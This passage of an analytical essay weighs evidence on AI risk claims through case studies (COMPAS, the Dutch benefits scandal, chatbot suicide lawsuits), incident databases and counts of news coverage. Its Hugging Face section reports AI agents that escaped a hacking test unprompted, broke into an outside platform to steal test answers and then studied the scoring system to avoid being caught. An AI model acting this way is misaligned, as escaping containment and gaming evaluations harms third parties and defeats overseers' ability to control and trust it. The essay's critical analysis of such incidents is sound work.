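Alexander's evidence about outsiders counts strongly against the idea that companies invented the fear, though some of his examples are less independent than he suggests. Hinton came from Google, and Christiano, whom Alexander cites as having left OpenAI and kept warning, was on OpenAI's board by the middle of November. Leigh Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, a reply to the criti-hype charge from the left, notes that a wolf does come in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Phillips also has better examples of outsiders, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of risks to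 banking systems and has no AI model to sell.

Amodei's record from 2013 shows that he is sincere, but several critics already grant that. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, although Phillips quotes him on X calling AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. Ball also thinks the warnings are more than cynical marketing. Their complaint applies even to sincere founders, because a founder can honestly believe that AI might kill everyone, conclude that careful people like himself should build it first, and raise billions on that belief. Seymour sums this up as "The risk is the justification". Cal Newport takes a similar view in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. After talking to people connected to the companies, he thinks their futurist convictions explain much of their irresponsible behavior, more than commercial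 pressure does.

Whether the warnings benefit AI companies is a separate question, and the answer differs among the three versions of the argument. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction brought in investment. The claim that the warnings divert attention from present harms is harder to defend because so many people in the industry have asked the public to look at those harms. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticized the focus on doomsday at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a co-author of the finite-attention essay, is a vice president at Google. A company that expects extinction warnings to bring strict rules has a commercial reason to direct attention to bias and deepfakes instead.

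More evidence supports the version about capturing regulators. In the summer of 2023, company executives met President Joe Biden and came away with voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender call "toothless". By 2026, the same warnings were causing trouble for the industry. Sanders cited them in support of his bill, and the socialist-leaning magazine Current Affairs ran an article titled *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. Executives may still have expected to gain and misjudged the reaction, so the outcome is only weak evidence about their motives, which in any case don't show whether AI is dangerous.

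Ball describes another benefit to companies that Alexander's three versions leave out. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the platform Hugging Face, many reports described a model that had "gone rogue", and an investigation commissioned by OpenAI described agents acting as "coordinators" and "recruiters". That language treats the agents as the culprits. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, attributed the breach to the engineers, who had switched off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the best answer to the industry's warnings is to challenge this framing rather than the probabilities.

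## What reported cases and incident databases show

The cases in this table changed how people classify the AI harms involved, and they took from days to fifteen years to become public.

| Case | Start | Public exposure | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS risk scores | First use in New York, 2001 | May 2016 | Journalists |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Risk model in use from 2013 | 2017 and 2018 | A lawyer, the ombudsman and journalists |
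| Death of Sewell Setzer | February 2024 | October 2024 | His mother, through a lawsuit |
| Death of Adam Raine | April 2025 | August 2025 | His parents, through a lawsuit |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

The cases that took longest to come to light involved harms that no single victim could see. A defendant may be surprised by his own risk score, but finding a racial pattern requires comparing thousands of scores.

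### The COMPAS score

COMPAS is the software for predicting reoffending that Crawford and Calo cited in 2016. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), bases the scores on 137 questions, which cover topics such as a parent's time in prison and friends' drug use but not race. New York State first tried COMPAS on people on probation in 2001 and was using it almost everywhere outside New York City by 2010. The state did not publish a full statistical evaluation until 2012, and that evaluation did not compare racial groups. In 2014 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, warned that risk scores might be adding bias to the courts and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, so ProPublica's journalists carried out their own study.

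For *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the risk scores that a computer program had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Among those who were not, the program had rated 44.9 percent of black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were, it had rated 28.0 percent of black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants as lower risk.

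The journalists also described how scores affected the sentence of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. His lawyer had accepted a plea deal after the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's scores, said the result was "about as bad as it could be" and gave him two years in state prison.

Northpointe answered that its program was fair because a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company attributes the "false conclusion of racial bias" to statistical errors. But ProPublica's own figures support both sides' main claims, as they show when applied to 1,000 defendants of each race:

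| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Charged again within two years | 510 | 390 |
| Not charged again | 490 | 610 |
| Rated higher risk | 587 | 347 |
| Rated higher risk but not charged again | 220 | 143 |
| Wrong ratings as a share of all higher-risk ratings | 37% | 41% |
| Wrong ratings as a share of people not charged again | 45% | 23% |

A judge needs the 37 and 41 percent figures, which are close, to decide how far to trust a higher-risk rating. The gap between 45 and 23 percent is much larger, and it matters to defendants who are not going to reoffend.

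Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. If two groups reoffend at different rates, no score can be equally reliable for both and also give both the same error rates, unless it predicts perfectly. The table shows that a larger share of black defendants in Broward County faced new charges, so an equally reliable program rates more of them as higher risk. It therefore gives that rating wrongly to a larger share of the black defendants who are not charged again.

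But passing Northpointe's test is weak evidence of fairness. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes how a designer can make a score look equally reliable by ignoring information about the favored group, much as lenders once did when they refused mortgages to whole neighborhoods. New charges are also an imperfect measure of new crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the 510 in the table is too high relative to the 390. ProPublica found that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score after it adjusted for age, gender, criminal history and reoffending, but equivant disputes those statistical models too.

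The legal response came quickly but changed little, and courts continued to use risk scores. In July 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider the scores but could not let them decide a sentence, and it required written warnings about their limits. The court cited ProPublica's story, according to a critique of that story in the AI Incident Database. The story had a bigger effect on researchers, who began studying how to define fairness as a problem in its own right.

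### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits. Under the rule it applied, a family could lose the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications staff should check, and the model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality.

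Parents got the demand for money but could not see the score behind it. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose clients had lost their benefits in 2014, fought the authority for years. The national ombudsman criticized its conduct in 2017, and from 2018 reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, together with a few persistent members of parliament, uncovered the extent of the problem. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

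Parents became entitled to at least €30,000 each in compensation. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The government later opened a public register of the algorithms it uses.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was first reported as a story about a harsh fraud policy. The algorithm became prominent later, especially after Amnesty International published *Xenophobic Machines* in 2021, and the scandal is now a standard example of harm from AI. That description is only partly right, because the model helped decide whom to investigate, but officials and courts enforced the repayment rule, which would have been just as ruinous for an honest family picked at random.

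Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, credit investigative journalists with helping to expose both this scandal and COMPAS. They argue that reporters can find harms that companies' own risk assessments miss, because reporters are independent of the companies and have access to the people affected. The Dutch case supports this argument, though the reporters built on years of work by a lawyer and an ombudsman.

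### Two deaths and the chatbot lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and argues that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times.

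Nobody would have connected the deaths with AI if the parents had not looked at their sons' conversations. Because the parents sued, reporters had detailed court documents to quote from the first day. The Raine story also led to a rise in web searches.

In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's suit go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The defendants, Character.AI and Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. By then OpenAI had added parental controls, and Character.AI had stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In October 2025 California passed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

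After the Raine suit, the attorneys general of California and Delaware met OpenAI's lawyers and wrote to the company about children's safety, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then spoke to Sam Altman and was "encouraged", according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Within a year of these talks, in June 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced what he called the first lawsuit by a state against OpenAI.

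By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The states accuse the company of harming children and of deceiving adults with a product that gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia. The kind of loss two families had suffered privately was by then recognized as a present harm, with its own laws and lawsuits.

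### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Without being told to, hundreds of AI agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, citing Reuters, reports that the escape began on 9 July and the attack on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own.

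OpenAI says it learned of the attack from the victim. But its staff had seen agents break out of test environments as early as May, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

The explanation came ten days after the attack, faster than in the COMPAS case, but it depended on two companies choosing to publish. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out that none of the policies meant to manage risks from the most advanced models would have required the companies to tell the public or the government. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) also writes that AI developers had long expected such an incident, which she calls an "open secret" among them.

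Before Hugging Face knew the source of the attack, it wrote in its announcement that the attack matched the "'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting". Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the announcement.

The break-in made a long-discussed hypothetical a past harm, with a victim, a date and a police report. It confirmed only a limited prediction. The agents were pursuing a good test score, and the incident doesn't show that they could have kept going once people were trying to stop them. But it does disprove the claim that an AI system will never break out and attack a third party without instructions.

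### Two lessons from one break-in

Critics of the industry immediately objected to headlines like *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Timnit Gebru called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" in a post quoted in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). She had expected someone to go to prison, but the press was instead discussing rogue models and "not what OpenAI just did".

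Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, blamed the company's engineering, as Melanie Mitchell did. In the institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she said OpenAI neglected basic practices that "could have perfectly prevented this incident".

AI safety researchers worried more about what the agents had been trying to do. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with two other researchers reviewing the records. She told Axios that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers and began to study the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. She compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can replace it. She considers relying on better-secured test environments a "losing battle",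 because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months.

Khlaaf and Cotra can both be right. Ordinary care might well have prevented this break-in, since OpenAI had lowered its models' safeguards for the test and missed warning signs, but Cotra's argument is about future break-ins. Her evidence has limits because the investigators relied on AI agents to sort through more than 70,000 messages and files, and one of those agents had taken part in the attack. The investigators do not believe it deceived them, but they cannot rule it out.

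In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) accepts that AI safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication, because they had warned about this kind of event while enthusiasts called it speculative. But she thinks the existential frame leads lawmakers to the wrong remedies, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced the day after OpenAI's announcement. The Act would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build the means to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. She argues that a kill switch is a remedy for machines that are too powerful, when the problem was a company that had disabled its own safeguards. She prefers independent audits, compulsory incident reports and liability for harm to outsiders.

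Some people who fear catastrophe want similar measures. Toner proposes regular tests of the models that companies use internally and, in the longer run, resident examiners like those that regulators place inside big banks. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container, and said people would demand accountability rather than marvel at the chemical. The two camps disagree about whether such measures will be enough. Some in the safety camp, such as Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, renewed their call for an international ban on superintelligence.

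State governments treated the break-in as a matter of corporate responsibility. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. "This is exactly what we are worried about with artificial intelligence", said Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a whole community. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

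Bonta uses both frames. He dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A few pages later he quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A prosecutor can easily use both, because a worse possible outcome means the company should have been more careful.

### From news article to database entry

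Two public databases collect cases like these. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs one of them, the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a link to a report. Editors check whether the report describes an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, then either open a new numbered incident or add it to an existing one. They also record when the event happened, who allegedly built and used the system, and whom it harmed.

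COMPAS is Incident 11, with 15 reports. One is *ProPublica Is Wrong In Charging Racial Bias In An Algorithm* (2018), from the American Council on Science and Health. An entry therefore shows that someone has alleged a harm, and the reports filed under it may conflict on whether the harm occurred.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, launched its AI Incidents Monitor in 2023. The monitor relies mostly on software, which scans news from around the world, picks out articles that seem to describe harm from AI, groups those about the same event and classifies each event. The OECD counts an event as an incident if AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and as a hazard if it plausibly could have.

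The AI Incident Database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 of them for 2024, up 56 percent from 2023. The OECD's monitor adds hundreds of incidents and hazards a month. Its total is much higher mainly because it uses software, which can process far more articles than the database's few editors can, and because it includes hazards. Neither total is an estimate of how much harm AI does.

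### What the databases miss

Both databases depend on the news. Allaham and colleagues note that the news has its own biases about what deserves coverage, and that assessments of AI's risks usually under-represent the Middle East and Africa. An event is most likely to be recorded if it has a date, a victim willing to talk and an obvious link to AI.

Slow harms often lack a clear event to report. If hiring software turns away older applicants a little more often than it should, the harm can't be tied to a particular day, and the applicants never learn why they were rejected. A translator whose rates fall by a tenth each year has no story to offer a reporter. Such harms usually become visible only after someone gathers the data, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, and even then they may count as a single incident. COMPAS had scored thousands of people in one Florida county alone, but it has one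 database entry, just as a chatbot's single bad answer does.

Other harms go unrecorded because the people who know about them don't disclose them. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The public had heard about only some of them. Under-recording therefore affects the events that worry AI safety researchers as well as the everyday harms that AI ethics researchers study.

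The growth in the totals is also hard to interpret. Wider use of AI would produce more incidents even if each system became safer, and reporters who once ignored software errors may now write about them when they involve AI.

Incident databases cannot record a harm that has not happened. The OECD's hazards come closest, but they too begin with something a journalist could report. The absence of future harms from the databases is therefore no evidence that extinction is unlikely. In June 2026, for example, neither database could have contained an attack on an outside company that AI agents had planned and carried out on their own, but such an attack had happened by July.

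### What one case can prove

A single well-documented case proves that a harm is possible, which can be enough to justify a safeguard, particularly if the harm is severe and the safeguard is cheap. It can't show how common the harm is, because calculating a rate also requires knowing how many times nothing went wrong. Eighty losses of control in a hundred test runs would be a far higher rate than eighty in ten million.

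COMPAS is an exception among these cases because ProPublica had the scores of everyone in its sample, including the people the program had judged correctly. ProPublica could therefore calculate error rates, though only for one program in one county. Angwin and colleagues also describe a 2016 study of about 35,000 federal offenders scored with a different tool. Black offenders got higher average scores, but the researchers concluded that bias did not explain the difference.

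Rates are harder to establish for the chatbot cases because the cause is in doubt. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some and harmed others. To find out how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

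## What counts of news coverage show

Studies using content analysis, in which researchers code a large body of texts by fixed rules and count the results, have found that existential risk took up a small part of the news about AI, at least until the middle of 2026. Critics of extinction talk often say that it dominates the news, but few have counted the coverage. The studies' figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest, and most of the studies sort harms by topic, not by whether they are past, present or future.

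### From 1.2 million links to 16,312 articles

Allaham and colleagues made the most detailed count in January 2025. They started with GDELT, a project that indexes online news from around the world, and searched it for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that used any of 41 terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "ChatGPT" and "deepfake". The search returned 1,218,058 links, which they narrowed down in five steps:

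1. They kept only national news outlets, to get rid of company and technical blogs. That left 235,636 links.
2. They kept only outlets whose political leaning the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated from left to right, and dropped those it considered unreliable or satirical. That left 163,314.
3. They tried to download the text. Most articles were behind a paywall or had disappeared, so they got 42,853.
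4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, decided whether each article described any effect of AI, good or bad. It picked out 32,439.
5. GPT-4o then summarized every negative effect in one sentence. This produced 47,731 statements of harm from 16,312 articles in 27 countries.

Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these statements by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. The researchers began with a published list of risks drawn from eight government and 16 company policies, and added categories for harms it lacked, including existential risk.

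### How much coverage each harm received

| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, deception, election interference |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Overreliance on AI, emotional harm, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse images, hate speech, sexual deepfakes |
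| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use, mining for hardware |

The shares add up to about 115 percent because one article can report several kinds of harm. An article that mentions both layoffs and privacy, for example, counts in the first two rows. About 8,250 articles reported a societal harm and about 1,180 reported an existential one, a ratio of about seven to one.

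That ratio exaggerates the difference because the societal category combines six narrower ones. Of these, economic harms appeared in 25.3 percent of articles, privacy in 13.6 percent and discrimination in 13.0 percent. Existential risk got a little more than half as much coverage as discrimination, and nearly as much as the content safety category, which covers child abuse images, hate speech, sexual deepfakes and violent extremism. A critic could reasonably argue that existential risk got too much attention, but not that it dominated the news.

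The percentages also depend on what is counted. The table leaves out articles that report no harm from AI. Existential risk appeared in only 2.8 percent of all 42,853 downloaded articles, many of which were about new products, investment or other good news. It accounted for 3.5 percent of the 47,731 statements.

### Regions and political leanings

Societal harms got the most coverage in every region, from 43.0 percent of articles in the Middle East to 55.6 percent in Africa. Existential risk's share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9 percent, compared with 6.7 percent in North America, and lowest in Africa. The sample is uneven. American outlets supplied 43 percent of the downloaded articles and African outlets 4 percent. Israel supplied nearly all the articles from the Middle East, and Latin America is missing.

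Outlets on the right mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles on AI harms, and outlets on the left in 6.8 percent. Environmental harm came up in 0.7 percent of articles on the right and 2.4 percent on the left. Outlets rated as least biased reported less on nearly every kind of harm than those at either end.

In Oceania, 23.1 percent of articles from right-biased outlets covered existential risk, the highest share for any region and political leaning, but Allaham and colleagues say such outlets were barely present in the Oceania sample. They also report that 61.5 percent of these outlets' articles covered societal harms. The two percentages would match 3 and 8 articles out of 13. If so, the existential risk figure rests on three articles, which isn't much evidence of a political pattern.

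### How reliable was the sorting?

To check GPT-4o's work, the researchers compared its labels with their own on the 1,060 statements. They used two measures. Precision is the share of the statements the software put in a category that really belonged there, according to the human coders. Recall is the share of the statements that belonged there that the software found. The F1 score combines them:

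F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.60 across 13 categories, which Allaham and colleagues themselves call suboptimal.

The average is misleading for existential risk, where precision was 0.75, recall was 0.95 and the F1 score was 0.84. Human coders had put 38 statements in this category. The scores imply that GPT-4o found 36 of them and wrongly added about 12 others. If it made the same mistakes in the full collection, it overstated coverage of existential risk, and the true share of articles was nearer 6 percent than 7. The sample is too small for a precise correction.

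GPT-4o did worst at recognizing statements that described no harm. It correctly identified about 5 out of 97 and assigned a harm category to nearly all the others. The researchers dropped six of their twelve categories from the main results because GPT-4o missed too many examples. One of these, system and operational risks, was the third largest, with 14.2 percent of all statements. Existential risk ranks fifth of the six kinds of harm in the table but was ninth of the original twelve by number of statements.

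The instructions to GPT-4o printed in the paper's appendix mistakenly define existential threats as unequal access to AI, which is the definition of a different category. Since recall was so high, either the mistake is only in the printed version or GPT-4o relied on the category's name instead of the definition.

### Topic, time and prominence

The categories describe what a harm is about, not when it happens, so past and predicted job losses both count as economic harm. The table also puts some fears about catastrophe in rows other than existential risk. Help with building biological weapons counts under content safety, and a financial system too complicated for anyone to control counts under societal harm. The share for all future harms is therefore higher than the share for existential risk, but it can't be calculated from these categories.

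Allaham and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the news seemed to focus more on "present tangible risks" than on superintelligence. Their method didn't measure this, though the conclusion is plausible. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American daily newspapers, comes closer to comparing coverage of the present with coverage of the future. It found that coverage was cautious and emphasized everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its makers or sellers.

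Counting articles also gives them all equal weight. A story on chip exports with one sentence about extinction near the end counts as much as a cover story on extinction, and an article that a few hundred people read counts as much as one that millions read. If editors put warnings of doom in headlines and stories about bias on the inside pages, readers could reasonably feel that such warnings were everywhere, even though the count showed few of them.

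The search terms and paywalls also affected which articles were in the sample. The terms included "deepfake", "facial recognition" and "predictive policing", so an article about one of these could qualify without using the words "artificial intelligence". The list had no similarly specific term for extinction, although most articles about superintelligence would have matched one of the general terms.

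Finally, the shares are averages over 34 months, which can hide a short surge. The sample has about 480 articles on AI harms per month, of which about 35 mention existential risk. Suppose that in one further month the number mentioning it rose tenfold to 350 and everything else stayed the same. Existential risk would appear in 44 percent of that month's articles, but the average for the whole period would rise only from 7.2 to about 9 percent. People who remember extinction being all over the news in the spring of 2023 may therefore be right about those weeks.

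To find out whether other harms lost coverage during such a surge, someone would have to count the articles on each harm before, during and after it.

### The same kind of news, sorted differently

In July 2025 the same team published a second count, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It used much the same method for the same period but covered only six countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The team found 12,385 articles that reported harms, and sorted the harms into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks from universities, governments and companies. GPT-4o did much better than in the first count, with an average F1 score of 0.90 on 300 statements, probably in part because seven broad categories are easier to tell apart than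 the 32 labels used before.

Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 36 percent of the articles, and malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks and propaganda, appeared in 33 percent. Harm from the way people use AI, such as relying on it too much, was the least covered category, at 9 percent.

None of the seven categories is for existential risk alone. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 19 percent of articles. This category covers AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, but also software that is unreliable or hard to explain, and the welfare of AI systems. A writer could quote the 19 percent to argue that the press was obsessed with rogue AI, or the 7 percent from January to argue the opposite, even though both figures come from the same researchers and the same three years of news.

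Allaham and colleagues also compared the news with experts' lists of risks. Malicious use ranked second of seven risk categories in the news and third in the expert documents, 71 percent of which mention it. Misinformation ranked fifth in the news and last in the expert documents, though 46 percent of them mention it. They conclude that journalists pay more attention than researchers to tangible effects on society. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because a difference of one or two places out of seven is small and the percentages are not comparable. An expert listing risks tries to include everything, while a reporter usually writes about one event.

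The July study is more useful on American politics because the researchers looked at what outlets meant by each harm. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-biased outlets and 24.9 percent of those from left-biased ones, but the two sides were describing nearly opposite problems. Right-biased outlets complained, for example, that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of color and that ChatGPT was skewed against conservatives. Left-biased outlets covered mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color and the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when a face recognition tool wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. The higher figure for right-biased outlets therefore doesn't show that they worried more about the harms that AI ethics researchers study.

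On system safety, left-wing outlets wrote about failures such as ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails, while right-wing outlets focused on extinction and loss of control. This fits the gap between 9.1 and 6.8 percent in the January study, and is evidence against the idea that extinction is mainly a concern of the liberal press.

The outlets in the July study also help explain why economic harms came first. Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC together supplied 30 percent of the American articles. A sample with more local papers or television news might have ranked the harms differently.

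### Headlines and the normal tone of the news

Worry about losing control of AI was growing in the press long before ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) recounts a 2017 analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, in which Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz found that this worry had grown, as had hope for benefits such as better health care. A later study of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* covered June 2020 to September 2023, including the spring of 2023, when existential risk reached the front pages. The coverage it examined was more critical and nuanced than common complaints about hype suggest, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*.

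Headlines were gloomier. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins (2023) examined British newspaper headlines about ChatGPT and AI from early that year. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites their finding that the headlines were often sensational and dwelt on warnings. This is consistent with the low share in the Allaham studies, because a headline can warn about cheating students or lost jobs, and headline writers generally choose the most alarming part of a story. Most people see many more headlines than articles, so Roe and Perkins's study may better reflect what the public noticed.

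Roe and Perkins found no strong political polarization in these headlines. A 2018 study of the British press had found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, bias and privacy.

To tell whether coverage of AI is unusually negative, one has to compare it with other news. Piper and Pearman (2026) made this comparison in *The Many Morals of AI*. They collected 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, plus 4,000 articles that their search returned but that were mainly about something else. Two AI models then rated the tone of each article and identified the moral a reader might take from it.

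North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than others to draw a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman accounted for tone, so most of it reflected a general habit of negative reporting. About 33 percent of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. North American articles on other subjects were negative more often, at about 41 percent.

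By this measure, North American journalists treated AI more gently than they treated their other subjects. The words that most distinguished North American morals from those elsewhere included "skepticism", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which fit criticism of companies and their present conduct better than fear of extinction. But Piper and Pearman did not count extinction stories separately, and the articles they analyzed end in September 2024, two years before the study appeared.

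### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

For more recent coverage, the best figures come from CARMA, a commercial firm that monitors the media for public relations departments. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, analyzed 6,006 articles from January to June 2026 in 500 leading outlets across 45 markets. These were the reasons for distrusting AI that appeared in the coverage, as shares of all such reasons:

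| Reason for distrust | Share |
|---|---|
| Job losses and automation | 20% |
| Misinformation, deepfakes and election interference | 19% |
| Cybercrime, hacking and fraud | 18% |
| Loss of privacy and surveillance | 15% |
| AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight | 13% |
| Autonomous weapons | 8% |
| Bias and discrimination | 5% |
| Help with making biological, chemical or other dangerous materials | 1% |

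The fifth row is the closest to existential risk, but it is much broader. It would also include a welfare office that lets software cut off benefits unchecked. Sanchis reports that loss of oversight was the leading risk in the 2025 coverage and that more immediate threats, including cybercrime and misinformation, overtook it in 2026. Bias, the harm most closely associated with AI ethics, is near the bottom. If other topics displaced it in the news in the first half of 2026, they were more likely to be jobs, fakes and crime than extinction.

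Coverage also became more negative overall. The share of positive articles fell from 57 percent in 2025 to 47 percent, and the share of negative ones rose from 13 to 28 percent. Mentions of opportunities still outnumbered mentions of risks by two to one. Of the 16 recurring stories about AI that Sanchis tracked, the top four were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and an arms race. AI as an existential threat was one of the other 12.

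These figures deserve less confidence than the academic ones. The firm gives no error rates for its coding and doesn't explain how it chose the 6,006 articles. The comparison with 2025 is also unreliable because the sample changed. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* describes the earlier sample as 12,000 articles from 37 markets, so some of the apparent shift may come from the eight additional markets.

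All of these counts end before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and the surge of news about extinction that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. A columnist in Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) described "a tidal wave of media coverage", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic, but neither counted articles. Existential risk may well have been the most covered AI harm that September, and its 7 percent share from 2022 to 2024 is no evidence against that.

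## What surveys of the public and of AI researchers show

In 2026 surveys, nearly three-quarters of Americans feared for human survival, but only about one in seventeen voters considered AI a leading issue. Both findings are accurate, because the pollsters asked different questions. AI researchers' answers depend just as much on the question. One survey found that hardly any of them worry most about extinction, while another found that half see a substantial chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

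### Questions that name the risk

In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent said they were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, which together make up the 73 percent reported in headlines. Fourteen percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all.

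The wording makes it easy to express concern, because the question contains both "could" and "potentially" and mentions one danger with nothing to weigh it against. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 100 could sensibly call herself somewhat concerned. The 73 percent is therefore good evidence that most Americans take the possibility seriously, but not that they expect it to happen.

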